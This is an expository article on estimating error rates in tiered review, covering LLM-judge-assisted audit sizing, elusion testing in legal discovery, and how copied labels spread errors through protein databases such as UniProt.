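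When errors are rare, a judge can look good and still correlate weakly with the experts. A judge that flags 90% of the wrong outputs in the unreviewed tier and 5% of the correct ones has a ρ² of only 0.16, because most of the outputs it flags are correct, and the gain is 1.19. At full weight, this judge would make the interval about twice as wide as it would be with no judge.

The method also requires that the audit sample be drawn at random from the same tier that the judge scores, and that nobody has used the audited outputs to train or adjust the judge. A larger sample does not make up for failing either condition. The usual margin of error becomes unreliable when the experts find only a handful of errors. If they find none, the rule of three is a safer guide.

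### How many expert reviews a judge can save

An organisation planning an audit needs to calculate in reverse, from the precision it wants to the number of reviews required. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the audit as a two-stage design. A language model first rates all *N* outputs, then people rate a random subset, selected with probabilities the organisation sets. Because the organisation knows these probabilities, the final estimate stays valid even if the model predicts human ratings poorly.

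Let *n*\* be the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. Kim's variance equation, solved for the number of human reviews needed with a judge, is

*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)].

In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.70 and an audit without a judge would need 200 human reviews. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. Having the judge rate more outputs helps less and less, because the number of human reviews needed never falls below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 200 × 0.30 = 60 here. In the running example, suppose the estimate for the 95,000 unreviewed outputs must be as precise as 1,600 human reviews would make it without a judge. That would take about 920 human reviews with a judge whose ρ² is 0.43, and about 1,350 if ρ² is 0.16.

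Kim also shows how to divide the reviews when the judge is better on some kinds of output than on others. If the kinds are otherwise equally variable, the design that needs the fewest reviews samples each at a rate proportional to the square root of 1 − ρ². Suppose there are 500 outputs of each of two kinds, ρ² is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and the target is again the precision of 200 reviews. This design needs 33 reviews of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Kim compares it with a design that needs 195 reviews, but 150 of those are of the first kind, where the judge is already reliable. Reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, so a realistic reduction in reviews is around 7%. In Kim's own comparisons with equal rates, the reduction reaches 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, and is barely 2% when the values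 are 0.6 and 0.3.

The formula requires an estimate of ρ² before the audit starts, and that estimate has to come from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the audit will be too small. An organisation that expects 0.70 and plans 65 reviews, but has a judge with a true ρ² of 0.40, gets the precision of about 106 reviews instead of the intended 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value. This matters most when errors are rare, since a pilot of 100 outputs at a 1.26% error rate would contain only one or two errors for estimating the correlation.

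### The elusion test in litigation

Lawyers have long argued about samples of this kind. In an American civil lawsuit, each side has to search its files for documents the other side requested and hand over the relevant ones, which lawyers call responsive. The files can run to millions of documents. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be responsive, people read those at the top, and the rest go into a discard pile that nobody reads.

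People have overestimated how much their document searches find. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced legal staff believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, when they had found about 20%.

The elusion test is an audit sample of the discarded documents. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, so it corresponds to the error rate of the unreviewed tier. Courts and lawyers usually care more about recall, the share of all responsive documents that the search found. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against calculating recall by subtracting elusion from 100%. In the running example, elusion is 1.26%, but the score sent only 60% of the errors to the experts, so recall is 60%, not 98.74%.

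Low elusion also makes recall hard to measure. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are responsive. Reviewers sample 1,500 documents from the discard pile and find 10 responsive ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. The estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from about 41% to 83%.

The main dispute is about documents that people did read. If a reviewer wrongly marks a responsive document as irrelevant, it is not handed over, and a sample of the unread discard pile cannot include it. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives a made-up example with 5 million documents in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*.

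| Group | Documents | Share responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked responsive | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

Using the elusion sample alone, the side handing over the documents would report a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Almost all of the difference comes from the documents that people read and wrongly rejected. Forrest chose that 40% himself, and real reviewers might do much better.

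Real cases support the same conclusion, however. Forrest cites a 2024 study of a large Irish lawsuit in which elusion-only estimates were too high by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues (2024) describe the same lawsuit in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* and call recall calculated from elusion "highly unreliable". Two of them had developed one of the two review tools compared in that case, so they were not neutral.

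In a more recent test, published in June 2026, the law firm Redgrave deliberately chose a difficult set of about 45,000 documents from a real archive, with a demanding definition of responsiveness. A team of 24 people worked with ranking software, and their elusion sample contained no responsive documents, which implied 100% recall. But a blind expert review of 1,000 documents drawn from the whole set put the team's recall at 64%, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*. The expert found only 73 responsive documents in that sample, so the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, which still leaves it well below 100%. A generative AI tool, given written instructions by one lawyer, reached 88% on the same test. The 64% reflects this particular team and its set-up, as the study's authors acknowledge, and other teams may miss less.

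The same gap can occur in tiered review of AI outputs. In the running example, experts who catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they review leave the reviewed tier with an error rate of 7.2%, nearly six times that of the unreviewed tier. An audit of the unreviewed tier alone would miss those errors. Measuring the residual error rate of the whole release also requires a second, independent review of some outputs that the experts have already passed.

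Courts disagree about how much sampling to require. According to Forrest, judges in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices rejected plans based on elusion alone and also ordered samples of documents that people had read. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) summarises a narrower ruling by a federal court in Washington in August 2026. The parties had agreed to sample the documents coded as non-responsive. The court refused to add a sample of those coded as responsive, because it would reveal only whether a party had handed over too much, which the rules allow. In Forrest's example, leaving out that sample would raise the recall estimate only from 37% to 40%. The court also refused to require a second check of documents excluded before the review began, provided that the parties sampled them at that stage.

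Cameron noted in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* (2026) that, as of March 2026, no court had ruled on the use of generative AI for document review in discovery. A ruling came that summer in Schulte v. LinkedIn. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 keyword searches, then let a generative tool make the final decisions on responsiveness while people checked samples from each category of decision. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and an error rate. According to Toal, Chepiga and Gotler's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), the court refused because the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection, about 204,444 documents, and to no specific failing. The court also held that LinkedIn had already disclosed what the parties' agreement required. In *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review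 Special Scrutiny* (2026), Arnold & Porter welcomes the decision for applying the same rules to generative AI as to older software.

That kind of consistency disadvantages the side that receives the documents. That side must show a specific failing before it can see the error estimates, which are often the best evidence of a failing. Customers would face the same problem if their AI supplier audited its own unreviewed tier and kept the results private.

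### When the auditors are wrong

All of these methods assume that the auditor's verdict is correct. If auditors recognise only 80% of the wrong outputs, an audit of the running example will on average find 1.01% wrong instead of 1.26%. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, the true error rate could then be as high as about 1.25% (nearly 1,200 errors) instead of 1%.

Auditors can also mark correct outputs as wrong, and when errors are rare this may matter more. If they do so for 1% of correct outputs and still catch 80% of the errors, the audit will find about 2.0% wrong. The true rate is recoverable if the organisation knows both figures. It subtracts the rate of false alarms from the audit's result, then divides by the difference between the auditors' catch rate and their false-alarm rate:

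(2.0% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 1.26%, apart from rounding.

If the auditors' error rates are unknown, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it corrects the AI judge's estimate towards the auditors' decisions.

The lawsuits show how unstable expert verdicts can be. In the Irish case, pairs of trained barristers agreed on anywhere from 56% to 97% of the documents they both reviewed, depending on the category. In one category, Harbison and colleagues gave four reviewers similar batches from the same process. At one point, one reviewer was marking 97% of documents as relevant while two others were marking 15% and 3%. The researchers attribute this partly to reviewers gradually developing their own ideas of relevance. They also argue that people reviewing an elusion sample have an incentive to apply a stricter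 standard than before, since each responsive document they find lowers the project's reported recall.

Blind review removes some of that incentive. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that recall estimates are valid only if they rest on independent assessments, and they mix blind assessments into the ordinary work. In tiered review, that would mean adding audit outputs to the experts' normal queue without labeling them as audits. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a second pass in which auditors see the original decisions they disagreed with and may revise their own, as long as someone logs each change.

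The Redgrave study shows why the log is important. After his blind review, the expert saw the AI tool's reasoning on documents he had marked as irrelevant. He changed 10 of them to responsive and called 6 more borderline. If those 10 changes were right, he had originally missed 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. But Cameron points out that nobody reviewed the expert's work, so the tool's reasoning may have persuaded him even where it was wrong. He also saw no arguments against the documents he had marked as responsive. A fair test would include arguments against both kinds of verdict and give the disputed outputs to a second expert who hasn't seen the tool's reasoning.

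### When the generator changes

An audit describes only the outputs the experts sampled from. Suppose a company updates its model halfway through the running example, and the error rate in the unreviewed tier rises from 0.5% to about 2.0%. The average is still 1.26%, but an audit before the update would give an estimate of 0.5%, and its confidence interval would not reflect the change. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend validating again when the instructions to the model change, the supplier updates the model, or the documents become substantially different.

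A judge can make an outdated audit more misleading. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 2.0% of outputs, and the audit showed that this was 0.7 points too high. If the new model's mistakes look more plausible, the judge might flag only 1.5%. Subtracting the old 0.7 points would then give an estimate of 0.8%, down from 1.3%, even if the true error rate had risen. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to certain kinds of change in the data, but the organisation has to know which kind it faces.

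Continuous auditing can detect a rise in the error rate, but slowly. Suppose the company releases its 95,000 unreviewed outputs over 20 days and audits 20 a day, and a new version raises the error rate from 1% to 3% on the first day. Over the 20 days, the auditors would expect to find 12 errors instead of 4. An alarm set at nine errors would go off about 85% of the time, with only a 2% risk of a false alarm at the old rate. But the auditors might not find the ninth error until most of the outputs had been released. Auditing 400 outputs of each new version before releasing the rest would take the same number of reviews and could catch the change before it reached users.

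## How errors spread from reviewed to inferred outputs

An inferred output can be wrong because the software copied an error from its seed. It can also be wrong when the seed is right, if the two outputs differ in a way that matters.

Both failures are familiar from protein databases. Biologists have established the function of relatively few proteins by experiment, and software labels most of the others by copying from proteins with similar sequences. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2007) reports that an automatic method put one enzyme in the wrong class with a probability of 1 because it closely resembled a seed enzyme that the database had misclassified. The comparison was sound, but the probability was based on how similar the two enzymes were and didn't account for whether the seed's label was right.

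Audit, Levy and colleagues (2007), in *CORRIE*, found that most of their method's errors were between closely related classes, where enzymes do nearly the same job on different substances. Small differences between proteins can determine which substance an enzyme acts on. They cite an experiment in which four mutations switched a transport protein from carrying hydrogen ions to carrying lithium ions. A label copied from one protein to another can therefore be wrong even if the two are almost identical.

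### Error rates along a chain

Let *e* now be the share of seeds that are still wrong after review, and *t* the chance that copying from a correct source gives a wrong result. An output inferred directly from a seed is correct only if the seed is correct and the transfer works, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*). If software then infers another output from that one, the transfer has to work again. After *k* steps, the error rate is

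1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*)^*k*.

This assumes errors never cancel. With yes-or-no labels they sometimes do, because a second mistake can turn a wrong "yes" back into the correct "no". The error rate is then [1 − (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 2*t*)^*k*] / 2. The table uses *e* = 2% and *t* = 5%.

| Steps from the seed | Errors never cancel | Yes-or-no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed itself) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.8% |
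| 3 | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 21.7% |
| 20 | 64.9% | 44.2% |

Cancellation between errors makes little difference over a few steps. After very many steps, yes-or-no labels are no better than a coin toss, and labels with many possible values are almost all wrong. In a formal proof checked by computer, *t* is zero because valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions.

Suppose the experts in the running example use their 5,000 reviews to produce seeds. Each seed supplies the content of 19 other outputs, so the generator's 3% error rate no longer applies to those 95,000 outputs. If 2% of the seeds are wrong, those 100 seeds produce 1,900 wrong outputs. The other 4,900 seeds supply 93,100 outputs, of which 5%, or 4,655, are wrong because the transfer failed. More careful review of the seeds could prevent less than a third of the 6,555 wrong outputs.

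Inferring from an output that was itself inferred can be safer than going back to a seed. If the nearest seed is so different that a direct transfer would fail 20% of the time, a chain of four short steps that each fail 5% of the time fails slightly less often, at 18.5%. The danger is that each step looks safe by itself while the differences add up. If every output has to match 95% of the previous one's content, the fifth inferred output may match as little as 75% of the seed's.

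### How a growing database deteriorates

A database that copies labels from its own entries creates these chains without anyone planning them. In 2002, a team including Gilks and Audit published a probabilistic model of this process. The model assumes that each new protein receives the label of the most similar protein already in the database, whether or not anyone has checked that label. Audit and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the model, later wrote that it showed how repeated copying can have dramatic consequences for a database's reliability.

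A stripped-down calculation shows why. Let *A* be the share of existing entries that are correct and *q* the share of new entries that experts review. Suppose that every other new entry copies an existing one, and that the source is as likely to be correct as the average entry. A new entry is then correct with probability

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)*A*.

The first term covers the reviewed entries. The second covers the copies, which need both a correct source and a successful transfer. Whenever this probability is below *A*, a new entry lowers the average, and later entries copy from a slightly worse database. The decline stops when the two are equal, at

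*A* = *q*(1 − *e*) / [*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)].

If nobody reviews new entries, *q* is zero and the share of correct entries never stops falling. Each doubling of the database then reduces it by about 3.4% of its previous value. The next table shows the share of all entries that are wrong, starting from 5,000 reviewed entries with the same *e* and *t* as before.

| Size of the database | Copy from any entry, no further review | Copy from any entry, review 5% of new ones | Copy only from the original seeds |
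|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 15.6% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.8% | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 49.7% | 6.9% |

Reviewing 5% of new entries helps little, because most later copies still come from unreviewed entries. To keep the long-run error rate at 10%, experts would have to review 36% of new entries. Copying only from seeds keeps the long-run error rate below 7% without further review, if the seeds resemble the new entries closely enough for *t* to stay at 5%.

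But *t* is unlikely to stay constant. As a database fills up, the most similar entry tends to be a closer match, which makes each transfer safer and slows the decline. Curators also correct old entries. The calculation shows which way unchecked copying pushes a database, but it can't predict the error rate of a real one. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) estimated an error rate of 49% for labels inferred by similarity, compared with 13% to 18% for others, but that gap includes differences between the proteins as well as the effects of copying.

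*Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the model to databases arranged in levels of quality. If each level copies only from the one above, the chain formula gives error rates of 2% among the seeds, 6.9% at the next level and 11.6% at the one below that. An organisation with such levels should publish a separate error rate for each, because the average would make the lowest level look better than it is.

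Database errors appear to have done limited harm to computational biology so far, according to Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. They suggest that errors may cancel out, disappear in the volume of data, or come to light in follow-up experiments. But such experiments are expensive, and Pop and colleagues add that few people have tried to measure the errors systematically. Users who act on one inferred output at a time, without a follow-up experiment, would have less protection.

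### Errors in blocks

The 1,900 outputs copied from wrong seeds are wrong in 100 blocks of 19. This affects an audit that takes whole groups, which is tempting because an expert who has understood one output can judge similar ones quickly. The design effect is the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of *m* outputs it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is now the correlation between errors in the same group. It is 0 if errors occur independently and 1 if each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* = 19 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10. An audit of 20 whole groups then covers 380 outputs but is only as informative as 38 outputs drawn independently.

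With *e* = 2% and *t* = 5%, ρ is about 0.28 and the design effect about 6. If better matching reduced *t* to 2%, ρ would rise to about 0.5. Fewer outputs would be wrong, but a larger share of the errors would come from bad seeds, so an audit of whole groups would be less reliable. If all errors came from seeds, finding no errors in 20 groups would show only that the error rate is probably below 14%. Applying the rule of three to the 380 outputs as if they were independent would wrongly put the limit at 0.8%.

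The simplest solution is for auditors to draw outputs individually at random from the whole tier. A random sample of 400 then keeps its ordinary margin of error for that tier, however much the errors cluster. When all groups are the same size, auditors can also pick 400 seeds at random and review one output inferred from each. If group sizes differ, they have to weight each result by the size of its group, or outputs from small groups will count too much.

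When auditors find a wrong output, they should also check its seed. In a sample of 400 outputs from different groups, they would expect to find about 28 wrong outputs, 8 of them caused by wrong seeds. With 28 extra reviews, the auditors would find those 8 seeds and, through them, 152 wrong outputs, most of them outside the sample. Without the seed checks, they would correct only the 28 wrong outputs in the sample.

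Blocks also make errors harder to detect automatically. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, describe a common method that looks for entries whose label differs from those of their close neighbours. They give a made-up example of eight nearly identical proteins, six labelled as coming from a worm and two as human. The two human labels are probably wrong, but such methods often look for much smaller minorities, sometimes as low as 1% of the neighbours, and would miss them. If software had copied one wrong label to all eight proteins, the method would find no disagreement.

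Comparing a block with other outputs that carry the same label can work better. *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* (Kunin and Ouzounis, 2005) grouped the entries of Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated protein database, by the wording of their labels and then compared the sequences within each group. One worm protein was only 96 units long, while others with the same label had more than 400, and the sequences showed no detectable similarity. The label had also spread to the worm protein's cow and human relatives, so comparing only close relatives would have found nothing unusual.

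### When a model learns from its own labels

Label propagation, one machine-learning method for inference from seeds, links similar outputs and gives each seed a fixed score, such as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". Each unreviewed output repeatedly takes the average score of its neighbours, with more weight on closer ones, until the scores settle. If two unreviewed outputs form an evenly spaced chain between a seed scored 1 and a seed scored 0, their scores settle at two thirds and one third. The method assumes that similar outputs should have similar scores, so it fails where a small difference changes whether an output is correct. The basic version also never changes a seed's score, so a wrong seed keeps distorting its neighbours' scores even if all the other evidence contradicts it.

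Pseudo-labelling works without explicit links. A model is trained on the reviewed outputs, predicts labels for the others, and is then trained again with its most confident predictions treated as true. Suppose a model trained on the 5,000 seeds accepts its own labels for 60,000 further outputs, and 4% of those labels are wrong. The next round of training then includes 2,400 new wrong labels alongside the 100 from wrong seeds. Training rewards the model for reproducing all of them, so it becomes more confident in its mistakes and may accept similar ones in the next round. Its agreement with its own labels will rise whether or not it is becoming more accurate, so the team can check its accuracy only against expert labels kept out of training.

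Language models make it easy to produce such labels, but filtering the labels by the model's confidence works poorly, as Jung and colleagues found with GPT-4. A language model that labels 19 similar outputs separately may make the same mistake on all of them. The errors would then form a block even though the software copied no labels, and reviewers could not find the block from a record of seeds.

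Muralidharan, Fox and Pop (2024), in *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers*, tested how much a model can change when it is retrained on a label it produced. The model was a widely used program that assigns bacterial gene sequences to a genus by counting short strings of letters. They took two real sequences that the program placed in different genera, *Allisonella* and *Dialister*, and created artificial sequences that changed one into the other, one letter at a time. Then they added just one artificial sequence to the training data, which the program had labeled *Allisonella*, and retrained the program with that label. Of the 1,811 sequences the program had previously assigned to *Dialister*, 1,596 moved to *Allisonella*.

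That case was extreme. When Muralidharan and colleagues added real sequences one at a time, the median addition changed 3 labels. The median was 7 for artificial sequences chosen next to a boundary between genera. But one real sequence changed more than 11,000 of about 112,000 labels. Genera with few training examples were the easiest to disturb.

These are counts of changed labels, some of which may have been improvements. Another test comes closer to measuring errors. It used 107 sequences from reference organisms, the specimens that define a species' name, for which the program and a separate database had agreed on the genus. After retraining on artificial examples, the program assigned 53 of the 107 sequences to a different genus. The program is an old, simple statistical classifier, so the size of the effect may be different in modern models.

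Pop and colleagues connect this work to model collapse, the deterioration that researchers have seen in text and image models trained repeatedly on their own output. They say nobody yet knows how much it affects the classification tasks common in biology. But the conditions for it exist. By 2025, one major archive of protein structures held five times as many predictions by the AI system AlphaFold as structures supported by experiment.

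### Limiting the spread

A similarity cut-off reduces *t* by blocking inference when the match is too weak. Suppose a cut-off lowers *t* from 5% to 1% in the running example but leaves 19,000 outputs without a usable seed. The other 76,000 would contain about 2,260 errors, an error rate of 3%. A stricter cut-off could not lower that rate below 2%, the error rate of the seeds. Reviewing the 19,000 leftover outputs would take nearly four times the whole review budget, so most of them would have to wait or be released on some other basis.

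Strict matching can lose less coverage than this. Audit and colleagues hid the label of each enzyme in a database in turn and predicted it from the others, accepting only predictions with a probability of 1. Their method labelled 92.1% of the enzymes, and only 0.15% of its labels disagreed with the database. The test conditions were favourable because small classes were left out and every protein was known to be an enzyme. The test also treated the database's labels as the truth. Pop and colleagues cite a 2017 count that found experimental support for only about 7,000 of 214,000 labelled enzymes in a major database. If most labels in the earlier test were also copies, that test partly measured how well the method reproduced previous copying.

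Even so, all the errors fell in 44 of the 799 classes to which the method assigned anything. An organisation would need a stricter cut-off or extra reviews only for those 44.

The cut-off has to apply to the distance from the seed, because a chain of close matches can otherwise end far from it. Goudey and colleagues compared 10.6 million bacterial enzyme records with the nearest protein experimentally confirmed to have the same function. In 19% of the records, the two sequences were less than 35% identical. There is little evidence for such labels, though they may still be correct.

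Inferring only from seeds limits every chain to one step. This again reduces coverage, because some kinds of output have no seed. Muralidharan and colleagues note that many enzyme classes in use had no experimentally confirmed member in the database. An organisation could spend part of its budget on creating seeds for groups that lack them, starting with the largest.

A second review of the seeds is often a better use of time than a first review of inferred outputs. At the prices used earlier, the cost rule justifies reviewing an ordinary output if its chance of being wrong is above 6.25%. An error in a seed with 19 copies costs 20 times as much, so the threshold for that seed falls to about 0.3%. Seeds with a 2% error rate are far above that threshold.

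| Use of extra reviews | Reviews | Inferred outputs put right |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred outputs at random | 5,000 | 276 |
| All seeds again | 5,000 | about 1,440 |
| The 500 seeds with the most copies, if these supply half of all inferred outputs | 500 | about 720 |

The last row shows the advantage of starting with the seeds that have the most dependants. All these figures assume the second reviewer catches 80% of the errors the first one missed. A reviewer with the same training and blind spots would catch fewer. The count of dependants should include copies of copies, since a correction has to reach them too.

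A trained model has no copies to count. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend finding and validating the training examples that change the model's output most. Finding them can mean retraining the model once for each example, which is feasible for a small classifier but very expensive for a large one.

### Provenance and corrections

Correcting a seed helps its 19 copies only if someone can find them. Goudey and colleagues use the term "staleness" for cases where a source changes but the entries that depend on it do not. In one case they discuss, 99 protein records shared the misspelling "Putaitve" for "Putative", which had evidently spread by copying. Curators corrected many of the early entries, but 83 records in GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences, still had the misspelling in 2022. A misspelling is easy to search for, but a wrong function looks like any other label. *Ureidoglycolate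 hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* traces a wrong function that stayed in databases for about 20 years and 90 releases, although experiments had shown the correct one.

A provenance record that only labels an output "inferred" would not have helped. Pop and colleagues argue that the record must identify the data behind each inference, so that people can withdraw the result if those data prove wrong. For a tiered release, this means storing the seed's identifier and version with each inferred output, along with the method, the similarity score and any checks. The software has all of this at the moment of inference and can easily save it then, but reconstructing it later may be impossible.

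Keeping records accurate also takes continuing work. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured provenance in 73% of them. About a tenth of those pointed to a source that had since been removed or merged with another record. They think this underestimates the missed corrections, because many records did not include the version of the source used, and a source can also change without disappearing.

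When a seed changes, the software should mark its dependants as doubtful, then infer them again from the corrected seed. In the running example, this would correct about 18 of the 19 copies, since 5% of transfers still fail. But if the correction is wrong, an automatic update makes up to 19 correct outputs wrong. A second expert should therefore confirm changes to seeds with many dependants before the software updates those dependants, and the organisation should keep the old versions so it can reverse the update.

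## Audits of protein databases with two tiers

UniProt, the main public database of proteins and their functions, publishes its entries in two tiers. Experts called curators have examined every entry in the reviewed tier, Swiss-Prot, and software fills in the entries in the unreviewed tier, TrEMBL. The January 2026 release contained 574,627 reviewed and 202,556,314 unreviewed entries (UniProt, 2026), so about one entry in 350 had been reviewed. At that ratio, the experts in the running example would review 283 of the 100,000 outputs instead of 5,000.

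A reviewed entry can describe a protein that nobody has tested. UniProt (2026) lists 576,073 reviewed entries in release 2026_04, dated 4 November 2026, and classes 66.9% of them as "inferred from homology", meaning from similarity to related proteins. Only 21.2% have direct evidence at the level of the protein. These classes describe the evidence that a protein exists, and the entry for a protein that chemists have isolated may still list a function copied from a related protein. But if nobody has observed a protein, probably nobody has tested what it does. At least two thirds of the reviewed tier therefore probably rests on a curator's judgment about an inference.

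### How an unreviewed entry gets its function

A program called InterPro first compares a new protein with known families and marks its domains, the distinct structural units within it. Several systems then use this information to add a name and a function, as the UniProt Consortium (2024) describes in *UniProt*.

The oldest approach uses rules written by curators. A rule in the UniRule system gives any protein with certain family features the annotations that experiments have established for well-studied members of that family, such as the protein's name, the reaction it speeds up and its location in the cell. A second system, ARBA, learns its own rules by finding features and annotations that occur together in existing entries. A recent expansion added 9,141 rules to ARBA, which produced 119,579,654 predictions for more than 20 million proteins, an average of about 13,000 per rule. A bad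 rule can therefore cause far more errors than a bad seed with 19 copies.

Many proteins match no rule. For these, UniProt uses ProtNLM, a language model developed with Google Research that generates a protein's name from its amino acid sequence. ProtNLM has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt previously listed as "uncharacterized". Some entries keep the label supplied by the laboratory that submitted the genome. Rembeza and Engqvist point out in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) that UniProt's own prediction system corrects only some of these labels.

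UniProt attaches an evidence tag to an annotation to show whether it came from a publication, a rule or a program. If a rule is found to be wrong, UniProt can use the tags to find all the annotations it produced. Family rules based on experiments also avoid the long chains of copying in the percolation model, at least where the rule's own evidence is sound.

About 17% of UniProt's reviewed entries list the places where the protein binds a metal, compared with 3% of unreviewed ones. UniProt invited machine-learning researchers to predict the sites missing from its entries, but every set of predictions it received contained many false positives.

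### Thirty-seven enzyme families

In the best-known audit, *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues compared Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL with GenBank NR and with KEGG, a database that organises proteins by metabolic pathway. They checked 7,255 sequences labelled as members of one of 37 enzyme families. Experiments had already shown how the enzymes in these families work, so the team could test each label without new laboratory work.

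A sequence counted as misannotated if it failed any of four tests. It had to match the known patterns of its superfamily, a group of related families that may carry out different reactions, and then the patterns of the family named in its label. It also had to contain the amino acids required for the reaction, and to score above a cut-off when compared with a statistical profile of the family.

In Swiss-Prot, the average error rate was at or near 0% for four of the six superfamilies. The other three databases, all automated, had much higher error rates. In each of them, 22% to 24% of labels in the enolase superfamily were wrong, and the average error rate in the haloacid dehalogenase superfamily exceeded 60%. Terpene cyclases were the exception, with error rates of 3% to 8% in the automated databases and 4% in Swiss-Prot.

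Two checks support these verdicts. Schnoes and colleagues searched the literature on 1,155 sequences they had marked as wrong and found experiments that contradicted that verdict in only six cases. Other laboratories had tested 27 of the proteins since the analysis, and the method had classified 26 correctly. A looser cut-off lowered the error rates somewhat but left most verdicts unchanged.

About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, in which the label is more specific than the evidence allows. One protein, for instance, was labelled "mandelate racemase" but matched a different family in the same superfamily. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling such a protein only as a member of its superfamily. This would prevent many errors, but researchers would learn less from each label, because it would no longer name a reaction.

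The error rate among new entries rose from almost nothing in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues suspect that copying was a main cause. When they mapped similar sequences year by year, they often found that a single mislabelled protein was later joined by similar ones with the same wrong label. In the mandelate racemase case, 11 other very similar sequences shared the wrong label. But GenBank's records did not show how most entries had got their labels, and a program that mislabelled each similar protein separately would have produced the same pattern.

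The team warns against applying these error rates to all annotations. It chose superfamilies in which close relatives carry out different reactions, which makes copying annotations unusually risky. Rates also varied widely within a superfamily. Among the enolases in GenBank NR, one family had no errors and another had a 90% error rate. Neither a family's size nor the similarity of its members predicted its error rate, so these measures would have helped little in choosing which families the experts should review.

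### How reliable the reviewed tier is

Part of the gap between Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL comes from which proteins curators choose to review. Schnoes and colleagues note that Swiss-Prot contains a disproportionate number of the proteins that scientists know best, which are easier to label correctly. Comparing the databases family by family removes some of this advantage, but curators may still have picked the easier proteins within each family.

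Curators also missed some errors. Swiss-Prot listed a soybean protein as glyoxalase I, although published experiments had shown that it was a different enzyme and that another soybean gene made the real glyoxalase I. The misclassified seed enzyme described in *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* was also in Swiss-Prot, and the publication attached to its entry gave the correct class.

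Jones and colleagues examined annotations that curators had made with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what proteins do. They had no correct answers to compare the annotations with, so they estimated the error rate by adding errors of their own. The estimated rate was much higher where the curator had relied on sequence similarity.

They began by pairing each protein with a similar one and measuring how many of the second protein's terms also appeared on the first. They call this share the precision. It falls short of 1 because related proteins can really differ and because some terms are wrong. The team then replaced between 2% and 40% of the terms with errors at random, 100 times at each level, and found that precision fell in a nearly straight line. If they knew the precision of a database without errors, they could follow the line back to it and read off how many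 errors the real database contained:

error rate = (precision without errors − actual precision) / loss of precision per unit of added error.

For annotations made without sequence similarity, the actual precision was 0.758 and the slope was 0.706. Nobody can observe what the precision would be without errors, so the team estimated it in two ways. They first assumed that any pair sharing at least one term would agree completely if there were no errors, which gave 0.882. They then treated annotations from UniProt as perfect, which gave 0.851. Subtracting the actual precision from each estimate and dividing by the slope gives an error rate of about 18% by the first method, (0.882 − 0.758) / 0.706, and 13% by the second.

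For the similarity-based annotations, the estimated error rate is (0.442 − 0.305) / 0.282, or 49%. Because the slope is so shallow, this estimate would fall to about 30% if the precision without errors were 0.39 instead of 0.44. The two methods agreed closely here, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that both depend on rough assumptions. The estimate also changes with the similarity cut-off used to pair the proteins.

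Jones and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 33% to 43% of Swiss-Prot annotations contained errors, while Schnoes and colleagues found rates near zero. The studies counted different kinds of error. The earlier estimate covered five kinds of annotation in an entry, and Jones and colleagues also counted missing terms and terms that were too general. Schnoes and colleagues checked only whether an enzyme carries out the specific reaction in its label, so an entry with errors elsewhere could still count as correct.

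The project that supplies UniProt's Gene Ontology annotations already guards against copied errors. According to Jones and colleagues, its curators do not base an inference by similarity on annotations that are themselves similarity-based or purely electronic, which in effect limits each chain of inferences to one step.

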